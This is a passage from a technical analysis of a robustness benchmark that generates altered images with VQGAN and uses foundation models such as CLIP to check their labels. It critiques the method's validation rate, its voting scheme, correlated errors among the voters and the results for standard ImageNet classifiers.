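Esser and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's side of the quantisation step to the encoder's side as if the step were not there. The same device lets a classifier's loss reach the code. The program computes the gradient of the loss backwards through the classifier to the pixels, then through the decoder to the codebook entries, and copies it to the encoder's vectors. If v stands for those vectors and η for the step size, a plain gradient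 step is

new v = v + η × (gradient of the loss with respect to v)

The program then quantises and decodes the new vectors to get the altered picture. Changing a vector has no effect until a different entry becomes the nearest one to it, so equal steps in the code can change the picture by very different amounts.

The compression alone also alters the image, since G(q(E(x))) only approximates x, and this could account for some of a classifier's lost accuracy. Testing the classifier on photographs that had only been encoded and decoded would show how much.

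### One photograph through the procedure

Zhang and colleagues use a step size of 0.001 and at most 50 iterations. For a photograph with the label "dog", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the photograph, move its code one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and decode the result.
2. Run the reference model on this first altered image. If its answer is not "dog", stop and keep the original photograph.
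3. Otherwise, take another step, starting from the altered image.
4. Run the reference model again. If it still answers "dog", go back to step 3. If it gives another answer, discard the newest image, keep the one before it, and stop.
5. If the budget runs out first, keep the last image that passed.

The invented run below shows how this might go. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "dog".

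| Iteration | Probability of "dog" | Loss | Classifier's answer | Reference model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.90 | 0.11 | dog | dog |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | dog | dog |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.20 | cat | dog |
| 23 | 0.05 | 3.00 | cat | dog |
| 24 | 0.04 | 3.22 | cat | otter |

The image from iteration 23 goes into the test set with the label "dog", and the classifier's answer "cat" counts as a mistake. The program continues past iteration 10, when the classifier first gets the image wrong, until the reference model rejects an image or the budget of 50 steps runs out. The final images therefore tend to be close to the limit of what the reference model accepts or of what 50 steps can reach.

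If the reference model rejects the first altered image, the algorithm puts the original photograph into the generated set. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy on altered images using only the photographs that the algorithm successfully altered, so these originals should not count. Including them would raise the score because they are easy for the classifier.

The share of images that pass the label check, which Zhang and colleagues call the validation rate, depends on the step size. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, 81.6% of the images made for a ResNet-18 passed with a step of 0.1, and all of them passed with a step of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate is always 100% at their usual settings. But the algorithm always goes back to the last accepted image, so a photograph fails only if its very first step fails. A rate of 100% therefore doesn't show whether most searches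 ended after two steps or fifty. It is also hard to explain for the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where the best CLIP model disagreed with almost a quarter of the labels on unaltered photographs.

The step size also affected the final score. The ResNet-18's FMR, its accuracy on altered images divided by its standard accuracy, was 30.3% with the large step and 23.9% with the small one. That is a drop of about a fifth, although Zhang and colleagues say the change barely affects the overall results. Two laboratories would need to use the same step size and budget to compare their scores.

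Some evidence suggests that the images adapt to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their program often shifted colours, so they trained a ResNet that takes only greyscale images as input. If colour had been the main weakness, this model should have held up better. Instead, its FMR was 44.8% on images made for it, lower than the ordinary ResNet's 57.8% on its own images. In their examples of images made for the greyscale model, the program relied less on colour and more on the object's shape.

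### Comparison with attacks on pixels

The simplest pixel attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single change:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every pixel value by ε, whichever increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this several times and is a stronger attack.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu et al., 2018) explains why such small changes work. If the classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving each value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so even tiny effects add up. The paper applies the same reasoning to the vector from which a generative model makes an image. That vector is usually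 much shorter, but still long enough for many small changes to alter the classifier's answer. These changes can also alter the style or shape of the object.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of the two kinds of change add up. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.003 to the CIFAR-10 test images and then ran their own procedure starting from the perturbed images. The ResNet's FMR rose from 57.8% to 65.8%, whereas it should have fallen if the effects had added up.

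The paper describes this as barely any effect and suggests that the large style changes erase the small adversarial ones. That would explain an unchanged score, but not a rise of eight points. Ordinary variation between runs probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the paper's other results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet with the same standard accuracy, each on images made for that model, range from 54.2% to 57.8%.

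Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues use this experiment to argue that FGSM images do not mislead CLIP. They write that if the images did mislead CLIP, it would discard the heavily altered ones and keep the easy ones, which would lead to a high FMR. By that reasoning, FMR should increase if CLIP is misled. The experiment cannot settle whether FGSM images mislead CLIP, partly because the attack may have been very weak. The listed standard accuracy is 95.30% with FGSM and 95.38% without it. If the first figure is the accuracy on the attacked images, FGSM hardly fooled the ResNet.

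### Earlier searches, with people as judges

Song and colleagues had already dropped the limit on pixel changes in 2018. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people but that they label differently from the classifier. Small-perturbation attacks produce a subset of these.

Their method creates images from scratch. The generator is an AC-GAN, a generative adversarial network that takes a class and a random vector and draws a new picture of that class. It comes with an auxiliary classifier, which learns to recognise the classes. The search adjusts the random vector to minimise

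L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The first term, L₀, falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident in a wrong class. L₁ keeps the vector close to its random starting point, since the search might otherwise find the same picture every time. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows the intended class. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

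L₂ partly replaces Zhang and colleagues' label check, because it uses a second network to keep the image in its class. But a better L₀ can outweigh a worse L₂ in the search, so an image may still leave its class. Song and colleagues therefore had five Mechanical Turk workers label every image and took the majority answer. Workers could answer "N/A" if the image didn't look legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority answer was correct 99.6% of the time.

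Generated images fooled two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the classifier's answer on most images. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proofs cap an attacker's success rate at 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The generated images succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first and 88.8% against the second. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which don't cover larger changes, but it shows that many images that fool the classifiers fall outside what the proofs cover.

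An image counted as a success if the classifier got it wrong and the workers still saw the intended digit. Failure rates varied widely between digits. For the digit 1, about half of the images no longer looked like a 1 to a majority of the workers.

This test meets all three of Zhang and colleagues' requirements, and its images vary more than those of a pixel attack, but it requires a lot of labour. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier and had five workers judge each image. That is 50,000 judgements, and each new classifier requires a new set of images. Using a reference model removes this labour. But zero-shot CLIP must choose a class from its list even when the picture shows nothing recognisable, whereas the workers could answer "N/A".

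Omitting the check can make the results almost meaningless. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess misclassified images from five test generators. One generator, Sinvad, randomly changes the latent vector that encodes an image. When it was applied to photographs of house numbers, 90% of its images still looked like house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Riccio and Tonella excluded images on which the two assessors disagreed. Nearly all of the supposed mistakes were therefore correct answers, or at least not failures to recognize the original digit.

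They also tried two automatic filters that accept an image if it resembles the classifier's training data. On ImageNet the filters accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks that people rejected. Such a filter also would not detect that a 5 had turned into a convincing 1, because it doesn't identify the class.

### Searching without gradients

Zhang and colleagues' search needs the gradients of the model under test, so it requires access to the model's weights. A company can provide this access for its own classifier, but an outside tester usually can't get it for a commercial service.

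A genetic algorithm can search with less access. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, start from an image that the classifier gets right and make 25 random variations of the vector behind it. They rank the resulting images by

fitness = probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class

A negative value means that the classifier has made a mistake, and the search stops. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten best vectors, then combines and randomly changes them to fill the next generation, for up to 250 generations. The search needs only the classifier's probabilities, but it would not work on a service that returns just a class name.

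Two people then assessed each misclassified image. The table gives results for the smaller of two step sizes. In the last column, a real mistake is an image that both assessors considered valid and that kept its original class.

| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid with the class preserved | Real mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46 | 21 | 4 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37 |
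| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 63 | 23 | 27 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion model | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 87 | 77 | 36 | 41 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion model | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92 |

A tester could safely treat the misclassifications as real classifier errors only in the last row. Label preservation also differed between pizza and teddy bears with the same type of generator and the same classifier, so a tester can't measure it on one class and assume that it holds for the rest. Larger steps did not consistently reduce label preservation. For the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the share of valid images that kept their class rose from 62% to 69% with larger steps.

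Searching without gradients is slow. A search that uses all 250 generations makes 6,250 images. At nearly two seconds per image, the ImageNet diffusion model would take more than three hours for each starting image. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet run with VQGAN took 52,602 seconds on one V100 graphics processor, or about one second per image if it covered all 50,000 validation images.

### A sparse version of VQGAN

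The search wastes effort whenever VQGAN changes the object itself, because the reference model then rejects the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to identify which numbers in VQGAN's code mainly control style, so that the search could change only those.

They collected the codes of original photographs, marked 0, and the codes of the altered versions, marked 1. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two groups apart by minimising

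sum of l(e·w, mark) over all codes + λ‖w‖₁

where e is a code written out as one long list of numbers, w contains a weight for each of them, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This last term, an L1 penalty, pushes a weight to exactly zero unless the corresponding number helps enough to justify its cost. On nine-class ImageNet, 99.31% of the weights became zero. The sparse VQGAN lets the search change only the remaining 0.69% of the numbers.

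The evidence that those numbers represent style is indirect. The regression finds the parts of the code that differ between original and altered images, and these would include any changes to the object that the reference model missed. It was also only moderately accurate, at 72% for nine-class ImageNet and 69% for the full ImageNet on codes held out of training, where guessing would give 50%. The selected numbers overlapped little between datasets, so a tester has to repeat the selection for each new dataset.

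The savings in time were modest:

| Dataset | Full VQGAN (seconds) | Sparse VQGAN (seconds) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-class ImageNet | 521.5 | 455.4 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet | 52,602.4 | 40,946.1 | 22.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 28.5% saving in run time for ImageNet, but this is a percentage of the sparse version's run time. As a percentage of the full version's run time, the measure they used for nine-class ImageNet, the saving is 22.2%. They attribute the small gain to the extra work of masking and unmasking the code at every gradient calculation. Running the classifier and the decoder probably also takes much of the time, and masking does not avoid that work.

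### Unnatural images and worst cases

Some of the generated images look unnatural. Against a ResNet trained with DeepAugment, for example, the program produced images with a texture like chicken skin. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing in the optimisation rewards realism, and they agree that more natural images would be easier for people to interpret. But they argue that robustness tests are currently meant to expose weaknesses, including a classifier's reliance on misleading cues in rare cases, and that unnatural images can do this. They cite work in which training on partly masked photographs, which also look unnatural, made classifiers more robust.

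This is a reasonable defence of the images as a way to find faults. Riccio and Tonella similarly note that a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. If people can recognise the dog, the classifier's error is real. But the masking example concerns training, and an image can be useful for training without indicating how a classifier will perform in practice. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel attacks more relevant to security than to ordinary performance, because cameras rarely produce such corruptions unless they malfunction. The relevance of a dog with chicken skin to ordinary performance is doubtful for the same reason.

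Using a generative model makes test images more realistic, but only to a degree. Song and colleagues strengthened a pixel attack until it succeeded about as often as their own generative method, then asked people to tell each method's images from real ones. For one of the certified classifiers, people picked out the pixel-attacked images 92.9% of the time and the generated images 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These were small pictures of digits, which are much easier to imitate than photographs.

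Even if the images were perfectly realistic, the result would not estimate accuracy in use, because the program chooses images for their difficulty. Suppose that each of 100 photographs has 1,000 realistic variations, and that the classifier gets exactly one variation wrong for 60 of the photographs and none wrong for the other 40. Its accuracy would be 40% on images from a search that always finds the bad variation, but 99.94% on images from a camera that produces all the variations equally often.

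The search can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. It follows gradients for at most 50 steps, so it may miss the worst image, especially if the classifier's gradients are uninformative. It can only find images that VQGAN can produce, and some classifiers were trained on such images. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a training method that passes images through VQGAN's codebook, and Zhang and colleagues include a classifier trained this way in their comparison. If that classifier does well, it may be partly because it was trained on images from the same generator.

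Methods that alter one photograph at a time also cannot reproduce some shifts. For instance, the proportion of empty photographs varies among Koh and colleagues' wildlife cameras, and no change to a single photograph can reproduce that variation.

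## Foundation models as the check on labels

Because Zhang and colleagues check the label after every step of the search, testing one classifier can require 2.5 million checks (50,000 validation photographs with up to 50 steps each). Song and colleagues needed 50,000 human judgements per classifier, and their workers could make them after the search had finished. If people did the checks for Zhang and colleagues, the search would have to wait for a person at every step.

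Zhang and colleagues note that we can't tell from data alone which class an image belongs to, so the answer has to come from an outside source. Whether pretrained models can be that source depends on how often they are wrong and whether they tend to misclassify the same images as the classifier does.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and many programs lack one. A program that simulates the airflow over a new wing, for example, computes numbers that nobody knows in advance. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a remedy that Davis and Weyuker discussed for such "non-testable" programs. Testers run several programs written for the same task on the same input and look for differences in their outputs, a method called differential testing. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes differential testing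 as a pseudo-oracle because the other programs' outputs only stand in for the correct answer.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to neural networks. Their program starts from an unlabelled image that several networks all assign to the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image to maximise

(sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k) − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c]

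where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and λ₁ sets the balance between the two parts. The search keeps the other networks at c while it pushes network j away, and it stops when j gives a different answer. A further term activates neurons that earlier test images left inactive, which makes the tests more varied. In most of the image experiments, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, so the content stayed the same.

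For ImageNet, Pei and colleagues compared VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, starting from 2,000 photographs for each network. They found between 1,969 and 1,996 images per network that caused a disagreement.

When networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this as one of the main problems with the technique. Pei and colleagues labelled their generated images with the networks' majority answer. They then retrained three digit-recognition networks with 100 of these images added to the training data, and average accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points more than with randomly chosen images or ordinary adversarial ones.

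The technique also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But they found that disagreements become harder to find as networks become more alike. For two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took an average of 257 steps. With a difference of 100 images it took 616, and with a difference of one image it found no disagreements in 1,000 steps.

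*DeepXplore* treats all the networks equally. Zhang and colleagues instead test one classifier against other models and count it as wrong whenever it disagrees with them about an accepted image. This is reasonable only if the other models are more reliable than the classifier on those images.

### The reference vote

Zhang and colleagues describe their surrogate oracle in two ways. The method section names CLIP alone. An appendix describes a majority vote among three models, in which an image presumably keeps its label if at least two of them give the original class:

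- CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models that OpenAI released.
- CoCa, another model trained on images paired with text, which learns to write captions as well as to match them.
- ConvNeXt-T-CvSt, a convolutional network with adversarial training, which the vote includes because it resists attacks.

CLIP ViT-B/32 is considerably less accurate than the classifiers it helps to test. Guo lists its top-1 accuracy as 63.2%, while the ImageNet classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' comparison score between about 76% and 82%. Some of CLIP's apparent mistakes are errors in ImageNet's labels, and discarding those photographs improves the test. But even if every label that Volkov and colleagues consider wrong (roughly 12%) accounted for one of these apparent mistakes, CLIP would still misclassify about a quarter of the photographs. Better models of the same type now exist. One that Apple trained on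 a filtered collection of web images scores 83.4% in Guo's list.

The paper doesn't give the standard accuracy of the other two models. For CoCa, it links to a code repository without naming a set of trained weights, so another laboratory could not be sure of reproducing the vote. ConvNeXt-T-CvSt is an ImageNet classifier like the ones under test, so it is not really a foundation model. Adversarial training can also reduce standard accuracy, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 ResNet, which fell from 95.4% to 85.7%.

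A foundation model that is less accurate on ordinary photographs could still be more reliable on heavily altered ones, and CLIP's results under distribution shift are the main reason to expect this. Lower standard accuracy therefore doesn't rule these models out, but their reliability on altered images needs separate evidence.

### Half of the primate images

A label check can reject an image that still shows the right class, or accept one that no longer does. Wrong rejections tend to remove the strangest images, which makes the test too easy and raises the classifier's score. Wrong acceptances lower the score, because the classifier is marked wrong for correct answers. If a tenth of the accepted "dog" images now show cats, a classifier that recognises the cats loses up to ten percentage points of accuracy on the "dog" images.

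Zhang and colleagues also break down their nine-class ImageNet results by class, for the large (0.1) and small (0.001) step sizes. The table gives the validation rate and the ResNet-18's FMR, the share of its standard accuracy that it kept on the images that passed.

| Class | Standard accuracy (%) | Validation rate, large step (%) | FMR, large step (%) | FMR, small step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
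| Bird | 91.3 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| Dog | 93.3 | 95.3 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| Cat | 96.7 | 94.0 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| Crab | 96.0 | 87.3 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| Frog | 85.3 | 80.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Turtle | 84.7 | 78.7 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Insect | 93.3 | 78.0 | 33.9 | 23.2 |
| Fish | 94.0 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 25.1 |
| Primate | 96.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 | 28.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 81.6 | 30.3 | 23.9 |

(For primates with the small step, the paper's own table has 27.1% and its text 28.1%. Only the second figure fits the overall average.)

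With the large step, the reference rejected 52% of the primate images, and the classifier did about twice as well on the remaining primates as on the whole test. With the small step, the reference accepted every image, and the classifier did no better on primates than on the whole test. Fish and insects show a weaker version of the same pattern. The step size made almost no difference for dogs and birds, few of which the reference rejected. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the reference had kept only the easy primates.

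They attribute the rejections to the uneven mix of images on the web, which would make CLIP worse at recognizing primates than dogs. They don't test this, and the prompt could also be responsible. People who caption a photograph of a monkey rarely call it a primate, so "an image of primate" may match such photographs only loosely. Replacing "primate" with "monkey" or "ape" would be an easy test. Many of the rejected images may also no longer have looked like primates, and the paper doesn't report that anyone checked.

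Zhang and colleagues use the small step in their main experiments and argue that any remaining bias matters little because even the images that are easy for CLIP are hard for the classifiers. This argument is plausible when every classifier does badly, but less convincing when two classifiers have similar scores or when one does well on the classes where the check is weakest.

### Photographs that fail before any change

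The validation rate of 100% at the small step size is believable on nine broad classes. On the full ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/32 alone would reject about 18,400 of the 50,000 photographs before the search changed them, and a step of 0.001 is too small to correct many of those errors. The vote may do better, but it would need to classify every photograph correctly to reach 100%.

The rate may count the unaltered originals that the algorithm keeps when the first step fails. The nine-class results allow a partial check on how the score treats these originals. If each class has 150 photographs, all the standard accuracies and large-step validation rates correspond to whole numbers of images. In that case, 72 primate images passed, and an FMR of 62.2% means the ResNet-18 got 43 of them right, because 43/72 divided by 96% is 62.2%. The other classes work out the same way, so the score in that experiment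 covered only the images that passed.

If the ImageNet experiments did include originals, the effect on measured accuracy could be large. Suppose that 37% of the photographs fail at the start, and that a classifier labels 60% of these correctly in their original form but only 20% of the altered images. Its accuracy would be 35% with the originals and 20% without them.

Leaving out the failures creates a different problem, because the test then contains only photographs that the reference gets right, and these are probably easier for the classifier too. For example, a classifier that correctly classifies 86% of the photographs that CLIP gets right and 59% of the others has a standard accuracy of 76%. If the search had no effect, the classifier would score 86% on the altered images, and dividing by 76% would give an FMR of 113%. Measuring standard accuracy on the same photographs that pass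 the label check fixes this.

### What a vote adds

A vote can be more accurate than its members. If three models are each right about 80% of images and err independently, at least two of them are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If they all err on the same images, the vote is right 80% of the time and the second and third models add nothing.

For the cases in between, suppose the three models are right or wrong together on a share r of images and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then r, and the vote is right on 89.6 − 9.6r per cent of images.

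| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 |
| 0.53 | 84.5 |
| 0.67 | 83.2 |
| 1 | 80.0 |

The two middle values come from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compares 17 vision–language models (models that answer questions about images). The errors of two models from the same family, such as successive versions from one developer, had an average correlation of 0.67. For models from different families, the average was 0.53. *Hidden Clones* estimates that all 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

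Results for text models are similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard's questions and 60% of the time on another's. These rates were about double what the study's baselines predicted, or higher. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may make the voters less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

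Errors may be less correlated among image classifiers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found correlated errors to be less widespread among classifiers on CIFAR-10 than among language models. The three models in Zhang and colleagues' vote also differ in design and training, which should make shared errors less likely. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models err together, and CLIP and CoCa may share some errors because both learned from images paired with text.

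A vote can also be less accurate than its best member when the models differ in accuracy. If CLIP is right 63.2% of the time, the other two models are right 75% and 85% of the time (invented figures), and their errors are independent, the vote is right 84.3% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone. Correlated errors could lower the vote's accuracy further.

### The variance argument

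Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for using foundation models. They acknowledge that any reference has biases, but claim that bias towards a group of foundation models is preferable to bias towards a fixed dataset. In an appendix, they compare two estimates of the mean μ of the true distribution of images, one from a small model trained on a single dataset and the other from a group of foundation models trained on m datasets.

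Their main assumption is that dataset i gives the estimate

μ̂ᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the bias from the way people collected the dataset. Each εᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the derivation treats the biases as independent. Averaging the datasets, weighted by their sizes nᵢ, gives an estimate with variance

(n₁² + … + n_m²) / (n₁ + … + n_m)²

This variance is never greater than 1, the variance for a single dataset. For m datasets of equal size it is 1/m, so ten datasets cut it to a tenth. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar result for the spread of the distribution, and conclude that both approaches are right on average but the foundation models vary less.

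The independence assumption does most of the work here. If the biases of any two datasets have correlation r, the average of m equal datasets contains m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of r, all divided by m²:

variance = (m + m(m − 1)r) / m² = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

With ten datasets, the variance is 0.10 if r is 0, 0.55 if r is 0.5, and 0.91 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the variance is 1, the same as with one dataset. Adding datasets doesn't solve this, because the variance approaches r rather than 0 as m grows.

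Large web collections probably share biases, because photographers choose similar subjects and angles, and people post the pictures they like. ImageNet's photographs also came from Flickr and search engines, so a reference model trained on the web may share some of the benchmark's biases.

The assumption that the biases average to zero is just as important. If every web collection has too few night scenes, averaging does not reduce that shared error, however small the variance. Unequal dataset sizes also weaken the result. If one dataset supplies 90% of the images and ten others supply 1% each, the variance is 0.81 even with independent biases.

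The argument also concerns the average properties of images, while checking a label requires deciding what a particular image shows. A model could learn from a perfectly representative collection and still mistake a dog in an altered image for an otter. Since the benefit comes from combining datasets, the same mathematics would support a fixed benchmark assembled from many sources. The argument supports using varied data but has little bearing on whether models should do the labelling.

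### Attacks and shared weaknesses

A reference model is also a neural network, and an attacker can fool it. Zhang and colleagues ran a white-box attack, which uses a model's own weights to compute changes to the image, on CLIP and on XCiT-L12, an image classifier trained to resist attacks. The attack took more steps to fool CLIP, but it eventually moved CLIP's answer to the wrong class too. The published figures appear to come from a single attack, and CLIP started with much less probability on the target class, so the comparison is weak evidence that CLIP is more robust.

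Zhang and colleagues give three replies. Test operators can hide CLIP's weights and gradients, which prevents white-box attacks. CLIP also seems to resist images made to fool other models. Finally, an attacker who fools CLIP would still have to fool another model in the vote, which includes a network trained for robustness.

Hiding the weights would help only if the reference model were private, but the paper uses CLIP weights from OpenAI's public repository, so anyone can compute the gradients. The evidence that CLIP resists adversarial images made for other models comes from the FGSM experiment on CIFAR-10, which was inconclusive. The vote among models is the strongest reply, provided the models don't share the same weakness.

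A classifier that resembles the reference is probably a greater risk than a deliberate attack, since most testers have no reason to sabotage their own test. If the classifier is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, a change that confuses it is likely to confuse CLIP as well. CLIP then rejects the image, the search stops early, and the test contains only mild alterations, so the classifier looks robust. Pei and colleagues' search illustrates the problem, because it found no images on which two near-identical digit classifiers disagreed.

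Some classifiers resemble the reference models more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models agree more on errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* reports that errors in foundation models carry over to models fine-tuned from them. Zhang and colleagues test a ConvNeXt against a reference vote that includes another ConvNeXt. Rescoring the classifiers without that member would show whether its vote affects the results.

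### Comparisons with human judges

The search may also favor images that the reference wrongly accepts. Suppose an image of a dog is altered until it shows a cat. If the classifier labels it a cat but the reference still accepts it as a dog, the image has a high loss and passes the label check. The reference's error rate on the final images could therefore be much higher than its error rate on randomly altered images, and only people can measure it.

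Riccio and Tonella made such a comparison for the two automatic checks they tried, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and treat an image as invalid if the network rebuilds it poorly. Across three datasets and five generators, the checks matched human judgments of validity 78% of the time on average.

The average covers very different results. DAIV agreed with people on only 11% of the handwritten digits that *DeepXplore* had altered. Those images often have backgrounds that are not completely black, unlike the training data, but people could still read the digits. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, and agreement still averaged 87% because people also considered most of the images valid. A high agreement rate can therefore come from a check that accepts everything. The ImageNet part of the study used only 20 pizza images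 from each generator.

Judging whether an image is valid is also easier than judging whether it keeps its original class, which a reference model has to do. On house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their original digit. Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people instead of using automatic validity checks, because those checks don't test whether the class has changed. Asking CLIP for the class improves on them by testing this.

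People are imperfect judges too. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors disagreed on the validity of 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the generator, and on half of the images that Sinvad made for ImageNet. Images this strange may have no correct label, and a tester could reasonably discard them. Models also make different errors from people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports an error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, on a scale where 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

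Zhang and colleagues report no human check of their accepted images, though a small one would take little work. If people examined 400 randomly chosen accepted images and found that 20 no longer showed the original class, the estimated rate of wrong acceptances would be 5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A second random sample, from the rejected images, would show how often the reference had rejected good tests. The tester would need to repeat both checks for each classifier, because the search produces different images for each one.

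People can also help train the check. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how much an altered image differs from its original. It also uses active learning, in which a program selects the examples for people to label. Active learning improved average accuracy by 7.5%, and the whole method beat the baselines by at least 12.9%.

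Disagreement between models might help testers choose which images people should check. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) finds the 50 ImageNet training images that CLIP and two other image models each place closest to a given photograph. The classifiers built on the three models were all correct for 68.3% of photographs where the models shared at least 40% of these neighbours on average, but for only 24.1% where they shared fewer than 10%. Measuring the overlap requires no labels, so a tester could do it for every generated image and have people check those with the least overlap. This would miss mistakes that all the models share, so some of the images people check should still be chosen at random.

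## The score relative to foundation models, and what it found

After the label check, Zhang and colleagues count how many of the accepted images the classifier gets right. This share is the perturbed accuracy (PA). Dividing it by the standard accuracy (SA) gives the classifier's Foundation Model-oriented Robustness:

FMR = PA / SA × 100%

In the version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, a ResNet-50 has a standard accuracy of 76.26% and a perturbed accuracy of 30.59%, so its FMR is 30.59 / 76.26 = 40.11%. Swin, a newer network, has an FMR of 54.93 / 81.67 = 67.26%. If the search never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the ResNet-50 still recognises about 40% of the photographs it recognised before the alterations, and Swin about 67%.

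An earlier version of the paper gives slightly higher scores of 43.47% and 69.73%. Its abstract describes a single foundation model as the surrogate oracle, while the later abstract describes a group of them, and this change may have lowered the scores. The results below are from the earlier version unless noted, because its main results agree better with its supporting experiments.

Zhang and colleagues divide accuracy on the altered images by standard accuracy to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, but this only partly works. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a model with a standard accuracy of 60% should reach 46.4% on the new images, which is 77% of its standard accuracy. A model at 80% should reach 68.6%, or 86%. The more accurate model has the higher ratio even though neither has any effective robustness. The ratio can also favour a less accurate model.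 A classifier that falls from 60% to 48% has a higher FMR (80%) than one that falls from 80% to 60% (75%), although the second gets more of the altered images right.

### Seven standard classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Two of them, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. The paper groups the other five as transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how much information each patch should take from the others.

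| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | FMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 81.67 | 56.95 | 69.73 |
| Twins | 80.53 | 48.52 | 60.25 |
| Visformer | 79.88 | 47.82 | 59.87 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.05 | 47.68 | 58.11 |
| DeiT | 78.57 | 43.25 | 55.05 |
| ViT | 82.40 | 41.65 | 50.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.26 | 33.15 | 43.47 |

Standard accuracy predicts these scores poorly. ViT has the highest standard accuracy but the second-lowest FMR. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is only 0.25 between standard accuracy and FMR. Taori and colleagues, however, found that standard accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts very well. The narrow range of standard accuracy here may explain part of the difference, since six of the seven models are within four points of each other.

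Zhang and colleagues suspect that the transformers beat the ResNet-50 because of their training. Transformers are usually trained on heavily altered photographs, for example with two blended together, part of one pasted into another, or random patches erased. The ResNet-50's training includes none of these alterations. ConvNeXt is convolutional but is trained with similar alterations, and it scores higher than two of the transformers. This suggests that the gap is not simply one between transformers and convolutional networks. But ConvNeXt's design also differs from ResNet-50's, so isolating the effect of the alterations would require training the same network with and without them.

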